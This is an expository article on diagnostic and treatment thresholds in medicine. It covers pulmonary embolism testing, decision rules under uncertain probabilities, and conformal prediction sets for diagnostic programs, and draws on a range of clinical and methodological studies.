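Emergency doctors have applied the 1980 method most thoroughly to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung that can cause anything from vague chest discomfort to sudden death. If a low-risk patient's D-dimer blood test is positive, doctors order a CT scan with injected dye, and if the scan shows a clot, they treat the patient with blood thinners.

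Jeffrey Kline and his colleagues used Pauker and Kassirer's method in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) to estimate a testing threshold of 1.8%. A blood test could do more harm than good to someone with a 1% chance of a deadly clot because, although the needle does almost no harm, false positives can lead to a great deal of it.

*PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) puts the specificity of the D-dimer test at 40 to 60%. Suppose it is 50%, and doctors test 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a clot. About 495 of the 990 without a clot would test positive and go on to a scan. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* (Akhter, Kline and colleagues) uses a specificity of 94.6% for the scan. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the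 scan would wrongly show a clot in about 27 of those 495 people. It would correctly show a clot in at most 9 people. About three-quarters of the people who start blood thinners would therefore have no clot, and they would risk serious bleeding without benefit.

Newman and Schriger (2011), in *Rethinking testing for pulmonary embolism*, estimated the benefits and harms of D-dimer testing in 10,000 very low-risk patients. As reported by Freund and colleagues, the estimate was that testing would find 30 otherwise missed clots and cause 73 serious harms, 36 of them fatal. About 50 of the harms would be kidney failure from the contrast dye, 17 severe bleeding, and 5 cancer from the radiation. On these numbers, testing would cause more deaths than it prevented even if all 30 clots would have been fatal. But the uncertainty is large, with ranges of 6 to 60 for clots found and 4 to 69 for deaths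 caused.

*Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* (Lessler, Isserman and colleagues, 2010) used a separate decision model and found an average testing threshold of 1.4%. The result depended most on the risk of bleeding from blood thinners, deaths from kidney failure caused by the scan dye, cancer from the scan, and how often clots kill with and without treatment. Lessler and colleagues say there is little good evidence on any of these for low-risk patients. The agreement between 1.4% and 1.8% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because both calculations depend on the same poorly known numbers.

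There is also some doubt about how much patients gain when doctors find more clots. Freund and colleagues note that use of these scans rose up to fifteenfold in 15 years. Doctors diagnosed more clots, but deaths from clots did not fall, which suggests that many of the additional clots were small and harmless. *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* likewise links overuse of imaging to more diagnoses of low-risk clots, with minimal effect on overall mortality.

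### Eight questions in place of a test

A threshold is useful only if doctors can tell who is below it. Kline's team collected 21 variables on 3,148 patients at ten US hospitals and kept the eight that best predicted a clot. The result was the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria, or PERC rule. A patient meets the rule if the answer to every question is no:

- Is the patient 50 or older?
- Is the pulse 100 or more?
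- Is the oxygen level in the blood below 95%?
- Is the patient coughing up blood?
- Is the patient taking oestrogen?
- Has the patient had a clot in a vein or lung before?
- Has the patient had surgery or an injury in the past four weeks that required a hospital stay or a breathing tube?
- Is one leg swollen?

In the first test on low-risk patients, 1.4% of those who met the rule had a clot. That was below 1.8%, but the confidence interval extended to 3.0%, so a larger study was needed.

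In *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (2008), Kline, Courtney and colleagues enrolled 8,138 patients whom doctors were already testing for a clot at 13 emergency departments, 12 in the United States and one in New Zealand. Before the results came back, doctors recorded whether they thought the probability of a clot was under 15%, 15 to 40%, or over 40%. The actual rates in these groups were 3.0%, 10.4% and 31.1%.

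One patient in five (1,666 people) met the rule and had, in the doctor's judgement, less than a 15% chance of a clot. Within 45 days, 15 of them had a clot and one other had died of cancer. These 16 patients were 1.0% of the group, with a confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.6%. The upper end is below Kline's threshold but above the 1.4% threshold that Lessler and colleagues calculated later. In this group, 362 patients had a completely normal CT scan.

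The doctor has to judge a patient low-risk before applying the rule, because the rule alone cuts the odds of a clot to about a sixth. If 6% of patients have a clot, about 1% of those who meet the rule will have one, but if 20% do, about 4% will. Two early European studies, in which clots were more common among the patients tested, found clots in 5.4% and 6.7% of patients who met the rule. Freund and colleagues object that these studies were retrospective and included patients of every risk level, not only the low-risk patients the rule is meant for.

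Every patient in the 2008 study had a test anyway, so the study could not show what happens when doctors rely on the rule. Freund's team studied this in a randomised trial, PROPER. Each of 14 French emergency departments spent six months using the rule and six months on ordinary care, in random order, with a two-month gap. In the rule periods, patients with a low probability of a clot who met all the criteria had no further tests. In the ordinary periods, every low-risk patient was due a D-dimer test, with a scan if it was positive. Randomising whole departments meant that doctors did not have to switch methods from one patient to the next.

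*Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reports a trial of 1,916 patients. During three months of follow-up, one initially missed clot was found in the rule group and none in the control group. In the rule group, 13% of patients had a scan, compared with 23% in the control group. Patients in the rule group also spent an average of 36 minutes less in the department, and their hospital admission rate was 3.3 percentage points lower.

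Doctors found a clot at the first visit in 26 control patients but only 14 in the rule group. If the 12 extra clots had all been dangerous, doctors should have found more than one missed clot over the next three months. The difference could be due to chance, or some of the extra clots could have been too small to ever cause harm.

The trial's criterion for success was generous. Freund and colleagues wanted to rule out an increase of more than 1.5 percentage points in missed clots, a margin they had set when they expected about 1.5% of control patients to have a missed clot. Since doctors found clots in only 2.7% of the control group, a strategy that missed half of them would have been within the margin. The result was stronger than the criterion required, because the upper limit of its confidence interval was 0.8 points. Wiki Journal Club's *PROPER* notes that the trial lost track of 54 patients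 and no longer met its criterion in a worst-case analysis of the missing data. It also quotes the 2019 European guideline, which said clots were too rare in such studies for the results to apply everywhere. PROPER is good evidence for the rule in patients like those in the trial, whose average age was 44.

Many doctors still test patients who meet the rule. *Pulmonary Embolism Testing Among Emergency Department Patients* (2017) covers 3,024 people with chest pain or breathlessness at one US hospital. Doctors tested 25.5% of those who met the rule and found a clot in 1.6% of the patients they tested. *Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography (CTPA) Utilization in Suspected Pulmonary Embolism Patients* (Malik, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 164 patients at an English hospital, in which 47% of patients under 50 who met the rule had a scan.

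Regret may explain some of this. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) adds intuitive feelings about benefit and harm to the threshold formulas. In the model, a doctor starts testing at a lower probability than the plain formula supports when the felt benefit of treatment exceeds its felt harm plus four times the felt harm of the test. A doctor who vividly imagines a missed clot and barely thinks about radiation fits that description.

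### A negative scan in a high-risk patient

When the probability of a clot is high, a negative test may not be enough to rule one out. Akhter and colleagues reanalyzed the 2008 data for US patients with a Wells score above 6, which indicates a high probability. Of these 257 patients, 37.4% had a clot. Among the 130 whose CT scan was negative, 16 (12.3%) had one. Sixteen patients had both a negative scan and a negative D-dimer, and two of them had a clot, but that group is too small to give a reliable estimate of the true rate.

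Bayes' rule predicts a problem of this kind. A negative result would have to divide the odds of a clot by more than 30 to lower a patient's probability from 37.4% to 1.8%. Akhter and colleagues calculate from published accuracy figures that a negative CT scan divides the odds by about eight, which leaves a probability of about 7%. Some physicians would give blood thinners at that level, so a negative scan might not settle whether they treat the patient. Scanners have improved since the data were collected between 2003 and 2006, but in a later study with newer machines, 5.2% of high-risk patients with a negative scan still had a clot.

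Akhter and colleagues conclude that these patients may need more tests until their probability is below 1.8%. The aim is reasonable, but the number does not apply exactly to them because Kline calculated it for low-risk patients about to have a D-dimer test. Each test has its own threshold, which depends on its accuracy and harm. A leg ultrasound involves no radiation or dye, so it could be worth doing at a lower probability than another CT scan.

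### Tests with more than two results

The 1980 formulas use one sensitivity and one specificity for each test, which suits a test that is either positive or negative. But a D-dimer result is a concentration, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. A higher cut-off produces fewer false positives but misses more disease. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan, 2026) proves that treating a graded test as if it had one fixed cut-off makes the range in which testing is worthwhile too narrow.

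Suppose the meningitis test gives a graded result and the doctor can choose among three cut-offs. The sensitivities and specificities are again illustrative, and B, H and R are as before.

| Cut-off for a positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 95% | 0.6% | 17% |
| Standard | 95% | 80% | 1.2% | 39% |
| Low | 99% | 50% | 2.4% | 62% |

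With only the standard cut-off, the doctor should test patients whose probability of disease is between 1.2% and 39%. Matching the cut-off to the patient widens that range to between 0.6% and 62%. A patient at 0.8%, who would otherwise go home untested, is worth testing with the high cut-off because few healthy people would get needless treatment. A patient at 50%, who would otherwise be treated without a test, is worth testing with the low cut-off because a negative result would be convincing enough to withhold antibiotics. Having more cut-offs to choose from can never narrow the range, because the standard one is still available.

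Mungan's argument is about the model, so it is compatible with evidence that doctors test too many low-risk patients. Overtesting and undertesting can happen in the same hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that physicians tested patients at predictably low risk of a heart attack too often and patients at high risk too rarely. For pulmonary embolism, Mungan's argument suggests that the 1.8% threshold is too high if doctors use a higher D-dimer cut-off for low-risk patients, because fewer people without a clot would then be scanned.

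Some hospitals and general practices have tried cut-offs of this kind. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* reviews the Canadian PEGeD study, in which doctors doubled the usual cut-off for patients with a low probability of a clot. The share of patients scanned fell by 17.6 percentage points, and 0.05% of patients had a clot in the next three months. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* tested a similar method on 748 patients in Dutch general practice. The method ruled out a clot without a scan in 603 patients, three of whom turned out to have one.

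The higher cut-off did less well when other researchers applied the PEGeD method to 3,302 patients. The method would have cleared 1,621 of them without a scan, but 38 of these (2.3%) had a clot, a rate above both published testing thresholds. Nearly all the missed clots were among 414 low-risk patients whose D-dimer was under the doubled cut-off but over the one normally used for their age. About 9% of that group had a clot. Raising the cut-off for low-risk patients is sound in principle, but doubling it missed too many clots in that population.

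## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The doubled D-dimer cut-off looked safe in one group of patients and missed too many clots in another, so a probability from a study can be wrong for a doctor's next patient. Attema et al. (2018) make the stronger claim that clinicians never have objective probabilities when they make a diagnosis, only assessments of how likely each illness is. In *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2018) imagines a patient who asks for the chance of developing a disease in the next five years, and thinks the most a clinician can credibly offer may be a range, such as 20 to 40 percent.

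### Why a probability may be only a range

Doctors have little data on rare diseases. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) measure how plausible a probability is by how well it explains the observed cases, compared with the probability that explains them best, in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. Suppose a doctor has seen k similar patients and none had the disease. A probability of zero explains this best, and a probability of p is (1 − p)^k times as plausible. If the doctor keeps every value at least 0.15 times as plausible as the best one, the probability of disease could still be as high as 85% after one patient, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. Löhr and colleagues apply this method to crashes in a simulated driving task, but the arithmetic is the same for a disease.

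The patient may also be unusual in a way that published figures don't cover. Manski considers a clinician who knows something about the patient that the risk calculator doesn't use. Suppose a doctor knew from McGill and colleagues that 95 of 1,077 patients had bacterial meningitis and that 860 were lucid, but not how many of the lucid patients had the disease. The number could be anywhere from none to all 95, so a lucid patient's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 11%. If the doctor assumes that lucid patients are no more likely than average to have the disease, the top of the range falls to 9%. McGill and colleagues' full table gives just under 5%, but doctors have no such table for most combinations of findings.

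A doctor can decide using a range of probabilities if the whole range lies on one side of the treatment threshold. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) points out that the doctor needs to know only which side the probability is on. For the patient with the stiff neck, the threshold for antibiotics was 4.3%, which is inside both ranges.

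### Two rules that ignore probabilities

Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin or minimax loss, the doctor chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the doctor instead compares each action with the best action for each possible diagnosis, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If the patient has bacterial meningitis, the regret of sending them home is B, or 45.

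Both rules favour antibiotics when applied to the loss table for the patient with the stiff neck. The table could also include a fourth possible diagnosis, a disease that is nearly always fatal and that no treatment helps. Its loss is 90 if the patient goes home, 91 with antibiotics and 90.5 with a scan and neurosurgical care, because treatment only adds side effects.

| Action | Worst loss, three diagnoses | Largest regret, three diagnoses | Worst loss, four diagnoses | Largest regret, four diagnoses |
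|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 60 | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Antibiotics | 48 | 28 | 91 | 28 |
| Scan and neurosurgical care | 55 | 40 | 90.5 | 40 |

Under the worst-case rule, the doctor now sends the patient home. The untreatable disease is the worst outcome of every action, so the rule compares the actions only on that disease, and a one-point difference there outweighs a 45-point difference in meningitis. Minimax regret still favours antibiotics because it subtracts the 90 points that nobody can prevent, which leaves regrets of 0, 1 and 0.5 for the new disease. Unpreventable harm also does not affect the treatment threshold.

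Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option can change the doctor's choice even if the doctor doesn't take the new option. In the example with the three original diagnoses, the hospital might also be able to transfer the patient immediately to a specialist brain centre, with losses of 10 for viral illness, 60 for meningitis and 5 for haemorrhage. The best possible result for haemorrhage is then 5 instead of 20, so the largest regret of antibiotics rises from 28 to 43. The transfer itself has a largest regret of 45. A scan and neurosurgical care now has the lowest largest regret, at 40, so the choice changes from antibiotics to a scan.

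### The worst probability within a range

A less extreme rule still uses probabilities, but as a range rather than a single estimate. The doctor calculates each action's expected loss at every probability in the range and picks the action whose highest expected loss is lowest. Economists call this maxmin expected utility, after a 1989 proposal by Gilboa and Schmeidler.

Suppose a doctor thinks the probability of bacterial meningitis is between 1% and 7% and the only alternative is a viral illness. The expected losses at the two ends are:

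| Action | Meningitis at 1% | Meningitis at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0.60 | 4.20 |
| Antibiotics | 2.13 | 2.91 |

The worst figure is 4.20 for sending the patient home and 2.91 for treating, so the doctor gives antibiotics. Minimax regret favors sending the patient home, because that is at most 1.29 worse than treating (at a probability of 7%), while treating can be as much as 1.53 worse (at 1%).

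Manski shows that, in this kind of choice between two actions, each rule amounts to picking one probability from the range. The worst-probability rule uses the highest, here 7%. Minimax regret uses the midpoint, 4%, which is just below the threshold of 4.3%. A doctor who averages over the range uses the mean of the probabilities that seem reasonable.

### How unlikely is too unlikely

All of these rules depend on which diseases the doctor counts as possible. Without a lower limit on probability, the worst-case rule and minimax regret give a disease with a one-in-a-million chance the same weight as any other, so a remote possibility can decide every case. It would decide how to handle almost any headache, since almost any could be the first sign of something fatal.

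One remedy is to set a floor, a probability below which the doctor drops a diagnosis from the calculation. For example, a patient might have a 95.95% chance of viral illness, 3% of haemorrhage, 1% of bacterial meningitis and 0.05% of the untreatable disease.

| Floor | Diagnoses that remain | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | All four | Send home | Antibiotics |
| 0.1% | Viral illness, haemorrhage, meningitis | Antibiotics | Antibiotics |
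| 2% | Viral illness, haemorrhage | Scan | Scan |
| 5% | Viral illness | Send home | Send home |

The patient is the same in every row, but the recommended treatment depends on the choice of floor. Sending the patient home has the lowest expected loss, at 2.1, compared with 3.6 for antibiotics and 4.1 for the scan. When the only candidates are meningitis and viral illness, both rules recommend antibiotics whenever meningitis is above the floor, so the floor is the treatment threshold. A doctor who sets it without considering benefit and harm has still implicitly chosen a ratio between them.

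Setting a floor on the plausibility of probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose the doctor has seen 20 similar patients, none with meningitis. A floor of 0.5 means the doctor keeps only probabilities at least half as plausible as the most plausible one. The range then stops at 3.4%, and no rule recommends antibiotics. With a floor of 0.3, the range extends to 5.8%, and the worst-probability rule recommends antibiotics but minimax regret does not. With a floor of 0.15, the range reaches 9%, its midpoint is 4.5%, and both rules recommend antibiotics.

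Löhr and colleagues tested eight plausibility floors on a program that classified images of tissue and blood cells. With a floor near zero, the program gave every class nearly the same probability, which limited the worst errors but made the average result poor. With a floor of 1, which keeps only the best estimate, the program had the lowest average loss on clean images, but its losses rose fastest as the researchers degraded the images.

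Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose replacing the sharp cut-off with a weight between 0 and 1 for each possibility. The doctor multiplies each regret by its weight before looking for the largest. For the patient in the table, suppose viral illness and haemorrhage have full weight and the untreatable disease has any weight. The rule then chooses antibiotics if the weight on meningitis is at least 0.7, and a scan if it is lower. Weights do not fix the worst-case rule, because Dominitz and Manski prove that under that rule, giving a possibility more weight can move the choice away from the action that is best for it. They have not yet studied whether clinicians can supply such weights, and a weight of 0.7 may be as hard to justify as a floor of 2%.

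The framework also allows for a diagnosis that nobody has listed. The doctor has to limit how much better or worse each action could be in that case, because without a limit the calculation gives no answer.

### Manski's case for minimax regret

Manski argues that when nobody knows which treatment is better, no rule is uniquely optimal, though some are more reasonable than others. He finds the usual method of averaging over probabilities compelling for a doctor who can credibly say how likely each value in the range is. Many doctors cannot, and he cites the statistician James Berger's warning that an analysis with an inappropriate starting distribution can be "terrible in a practical sense".

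For doctors who cannot trust the probabilities, Manski prefers minimax regret because it limits how far the decision can fall short of the best one, whatever the truth turns out to be. The rule counts both overtreatment and undertreatment, in proportion to the harm they do. He cites Leonard Savage, who in 1951 called the worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic" and said minimax regret was not.

The worst-case rule and minimax regret can favour different treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out the comparison using the lowest and highest average result that each treatment could have. Suppose treatment A cures between 40 and 60% of patients and treatment B between 35 and 90%. The worst-case rule favours A because its lowest possible cure rate is higher. Minimax regret favours B because A's cure rate could be up to 50 percentage points lower than B's,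 while B's could be at most 25 points lower than A's.

Manski also applies the rule to a health service that treats many similar patients. In the example with a range of 1 to 7%, the service would minimise its maximum regret by giving antibiotics to 46% of patients, chosen at random, and sending the rest home. Its largest possible regret per patient would be 0.70, compared with 1.29 for sending everyone home. The service would also learn which choice was better. He accepts that clinicians may refuse to randomise outside a trial, and suggests that guidelines might instead tolerate some variation between doctors when the evidence is unclear. The argument suits hospitals and guideline writers better than a nurse with one patient, who has to choose one option.

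Minimax regret still depends on the ends of the range. If one doubtful study persuaded the doctor to raise the upper end from 7% to 20%, the midpoint would rise from 4% to 10.5%, well above the threshold, even if every other study found 3%.

### Unclear diagnosis or unclear treatment

Most people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, showed that ambiguity aversion makes treatment more attractive when the diagnosis is unclear, but less attractive when the effect of treatment is unclear.

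*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) attributes the result to the spread of expected outcomes. In the meningitis example, the expected loss of sending the patient home ranges from 0.60 to 4.20, a spread of 3.60. The expected loss of giving antibiotics ranges from 2.13 to 2.91, a spread of 0.78. Antibiotics make the unknown probability matter less, so a doctor who dislikes unknown odds will accept a somewhat higher expected loss to use them.

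Suppose the operation described earlier, which either adds four years of life or takes away one, has a chance of success somewhere between 10 and 40%. Its expected result is then between half a year lost and one year gained, while the result of not operating is known. A doctor who averages the two ends of that range would operate, for an expected gain of a quarter of a year, but one who decides by the lowest chance of success would not.

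*Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, a companion note to the 2013 paper, proves the same result for the worst-probability rule. It also covers a milder version in which the doctor takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest probabilities. With a range of 1 to 7%, a doctor who puts more than 54% of the weight on the highest probability gives antibiotics. Equal weights give the midpoint, as minimax regret does.

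When a test is available, an unclear diagnosis leads a doctor with this aversion to start testing at a lower probability of disease, and also to start treating without a test at a lower probability. The 2022 paper finds that the range of probabilities in which the doctor tests shifts but may become wider or narrower, so the theory does not predict whether such doctors order more tests.

In triage, the diagnosis and the effect of treatment are often both unclear, and these two uncertainties then have opposite effects on the decision to treat. Aversion to an unclear diagnosis cannot explain why clinicians hold back from treating suspected tuberculosis, and neither can regret or risk aversion.

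### Whether one best estimate is enough

The standard reply from expected-utility theory is that a doctor needs only the average probability, because expected loss is linear in the probability. Dominitz and Manski accept this as a point of mathematics. If 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 2.40 and antibiotics 2.52, the same as at 4%. The width of the range may justify another test, but it is not a reason to treat.

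On this view, a doctor who always acts on the top of the range will overtreat on average. The extra caution should go into the losses, where others can see and dispute it. The 2022 paper reports a related argument by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who thinks regulators and guideline writers should not let anxiety about uncertainty affect their recommendations. Others reply that it is reasonable to be cautious about beliefs one has chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

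Zero would be a foolish estimate of the risk for the doctor who has seen 20 similar patients without meningitis. If the doctor starts by treating every probability as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%, and the patient gets antibiotics. If the doctor starts instead with McGill and colleagues' rate for lucid patients, weighted as if it came from 100 patients, the estimate is 4.0% and the patient goes home. The second starting point uses more evidence and seems better. But where no comparable study exists, the choice of starting point can determine the decision, which is what worries Manski.

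### A simulated triage with few sepsis cases

Löhr and colleagues built a simulation in which the best estimate is badly wrong. A program has to decide what to do with patients who are healthy, have flu, or have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The costs are:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
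| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

One patient in five has sepsis, and a quarter of those look almost healthy. Another 15% of the septic patients, and 15% of the healthy ones, belong to a subgroup with an unusual presentation. The researchers removed all but about 6 of the 120 septic patients in this subgroup from the training set of 4,000 patients. About 27% of the subgroup has sepsis in the test data, but only about 2% does in the training data, so a program that relies on its training data will rate these patients as low risk.

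The method compares each new patient with similar patients from the training data to produce a credal set, the set of probability distributions that are plausible given the evidence. The set is wider when there are few similar patients. The method then chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loss over that set, counting only losses above a cut-off so that it focuses on severe errors.

Löhr and colleagues compared this with an ordinary neural network that minimises expected cost and with two networks, SQwash and AdaCVaR, trained to reduce their largest losses. They also applied their decision rule to the ordinary network's single estimate and to ranges based on disagreement among ten networks. The main measure was tail loss, here the average cost among the worst-off tenth of patients. Sending everyone to intensive care has a tail loss of 8.

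With 6 septic patients in the subgroup, the credal method had a tail loss of 6.7, against 10.2 for the ordinary network. Applying the decision rule to the single estimate or to the ten-network ranges also reduced the tail loss, but with about three times the average loss, because the program sent nearly everyone to intensive care. With 30 septic patients, the ordinary network's tail loss fell to 7.4, and the ten-network ranges did slightly better than the credal method, at 6.36 against 6.49. When the researchers removed all the septic patients from the subgroup, SQwash did as badly as the ordinary network. The credal method's tail loss stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 however many septic patients they included. The credal method therefore helps most when evidence is scarce, and a few dozen more cases remove most of its advantage.

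This protection came with a higher average loss, which with 6 cases was 1.97 for the credal method and 1.63 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network was therefore better by expected loss, even with misleading data. The table already assigns a loss of 20 to a missed case of sepsis, so judging the methods by tail loss counts severe errors a second time.

The penalty for missing sepsis is also mild. If a patient can only be healthy or septic, B is 18 and H is 8, which gives a threshold of 31% for intensive care. A hospital that considered a missed case ten times as bad as a needless admission would use 9%, and an ordinary network with those penalties would admit more patients without any special rule. The network would still underestimate the risk in the unusual subgroup, because changing the penalties does not correct a probability of 2% that should be 27%.

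## Predictive models that output a list of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, is another way to use a program whose probabilities may be wrong. It turns those probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses that contains the true one in a stated share of cases, such as 95%. That share is called the coverage, and α is the share of cases in which the list may omit the true diagnosis, here 5%.

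### Building the list

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version of the method. This version needs a program that gives each patient a probability for every diagnosis. It also needs the records of, say, 99 past patients with known diagnoses, which the developers did not use for training.

1. Give each past patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis. A patient with meningitis scores 0.93 if the program put meningitis at 7%.
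2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the cut-off. With n patients, the cut-off is the score in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.95, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 5%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are poor, because a poor program gives higher scores, which raise the cut-off and lengthen the lists.

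Three versions of the stiff-neck patient show what happens when a doctor applies the worst-case rule to such a list, using the earlier loss table and a minimum probability of 5%.

| Viral / meningitis / haemorrhage | List | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 94% / 3% / 3% | Viral illness | Send home |
| 90% / 7% / 3% | Viral illness, meningitis | Antibiotics |
| 87% / 3% / 10% | Viral illness, haemorrhage | Scan and neurosurgical care |

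These actions also have the lowest expected loss, but that agreement depends on the minimum probability for listing a diagnosis. If the minimum were 2%, all three lists would contain all three diagnoses, and all three patients would get antibiotics. A doctor might set a similar minimum by hand, but here it depends on how well the program did on past patients, not on the benefits and harms of treatment.

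The 95% is also an average over the many possible groups of past patients that could be used to set the cut-off. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that, because the guarantee holds for a group of any size, inexperienced clinicians may rely on groups that are too small. With 19 past patients, the cut-off is the highest score, and about one in seven hospitals that set it this way would get lists that contain the true diagnosis less than 90% of the time. With 999 past patients, coverage would almost always be between 93% and 97%.

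### Acting on the worst diagnosis on the list

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue that a list suits a decision-maker better than probabilities when the goal is to guarantee at least a certain level of utility with probability 1 − α, and to make that level as high as possible on average. They prove that the best policy for this goal is always the worst-case rule applied to a well-chosen prediction set.

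Their main example is a program that reads chest X-rays. They gave each action a utility from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity (a shadow on the lung) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| More tests | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

If the list contains only "normal", taking no action has a utility of 10 and is the best choice. If the list contains "normal" and "pneumonia", the worst utility is 0 for taking no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more tests, so the best choice under the rule is more tests.

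*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof of the guarantee. Whenever the true condition is on the list, the outcome is no worse than the worst outcome considered. The list contains the true condition at least 95% of the time, so this bound also holds at least 95% of the time.

Choosing the lists is the harder part of Kiyani and colleagues' result. Suppose the program gives a patient a 90% chance of being normal, 6% of pneumonia, 3% of COVID-19 and 1% of lung opacity. A list containing only "normal" covers 90% of the probability and guarantees a utility of 10. Adding any other condition leads to more tests and lowers the guarantee to 4. Since more tests have a utility of at least 4 whatever the patient has, the list may as well contain all four conditions. It then has more coverage than it needs, so another patient's list can be shorter. The method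 distributes coverage among patients this way, using data from past patients to tune a single number until the overall coverage reaches 1 − α.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of X-rays, using 70% to train an image-recognition network, 10% to set the cut-off and 20% for the test. One comparison method used the 10% to adjust the network's probabilities, then chose the action with the highest expected utility. Three others applied the worst-case rule to ordinary conformal lists, each with a different score.

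Maximizing expected utility gave the highest average utility, but it assigned no action to over 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. With α at 2%, the new method assigned no action to under 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. The new method also had a higher average utility than the other list-based methods.

Much of the 60% probably comes from the utility table. For a patient who is either normal or has COVID-19, testing instead of doing nothing has a benefit B of 8 and a harm H of 6, so the threshold for testing is 6 ÷ 14, or 43%. A program that maximises expected utility should therefore do nothing for a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19. Kiyani and colleagues drafted the table with ChatGPT as an illustration, and say that real use would need a more principled one. A heavier penalty for missed cases would make the ordinary method more cautious, as with sepsis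 in Löhr and colleagues' simulation.

### When the true diagnosis is not on the list

A 95% guarantee doesn't limit the harm in the other 5% of cases. When a disease is rare and deadly, the worst-case rule can therefore be less cautious than minimising expected loss. The lucid patient with the stiff neck has a little under a 5% chance of bacterial meningitis. If we again leave out haemorrhage, a list containing only "viral illness" covers just over 95% of the probability, so the worst-case rule is to send the patient home. Minimising expected loss narrowly favours antibiotics, because the chance of meningitis is above the 4.3% threshold for treatment.

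Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace the guarantee with expected loss. They assume that the list contains the true diagnosis with probability of at least 1 − α and that everything else about the probabilities is as bad as it could be. The loss of an action is then:

worst loss on the list + α × (worst loss off the list − worst loss on the list)

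The second term counts only when the worst loss off the list is larger than the worst loss on it. For the lucid patient whose list is "viral illness", sending the patient home has a loss of 0 + 0.05 × 60 = 3.0. Antibiotics have a loss of 2 + 0.05 × 13 = 2.65, so the patient gets antibiotics.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with two loss tables, one equivalent to Kiyani and colleagues' utilities and one that multiplied the losses for severe mismatches by ten. In the second table, taking no action for a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19 has a loss of 100, while needless testing still has a loss of 6. When the list contains only "normal", the new rule therefore switches from no action to testing when α is above 6%. With the original losses, it would switch only above 60%.

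With the original losses, Wang and Dobriban's method had a slightly higher average loss than Kiyani and colleagues' method but made fewer critical mistakes (choosing the worst possible action for a dangerous condition). With the tenfold penalties, the average loss of Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply as α increased. Wang and Dobriban's method had a stable loss and made almost no critical mistakes.

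The list-based rule had an average loss close to that of the method that minimises expected loss. When the penalties reflect how bad a missed disease is, that method already does well on average, and the list mainly protects against wrong probabilities. The rule's derivation assumes that the list contains the true diagnosis 95% of the time for every kind of patient. No method can guarantee this in general from limited data, so the experiments used lists with 95% coverage across all patients.

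*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) offers a compromise between the two goals by minimising the average loss in the worst α share of outcomes. This accounts for the size of the worst losses and ignores ordinary cases.

### A disease that is never on the list

A program can have high overall coverage and still miss every case of one disease. If 10 of 1,000 patients have bacterial meningitis and the program never lists it, coverage can still reach 99%, because the lists for the other 990 patients can all include the correct diagnosis.

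| | Patients | True diagnosis on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial meningitis | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Everything else | 990 | 950 | 96% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

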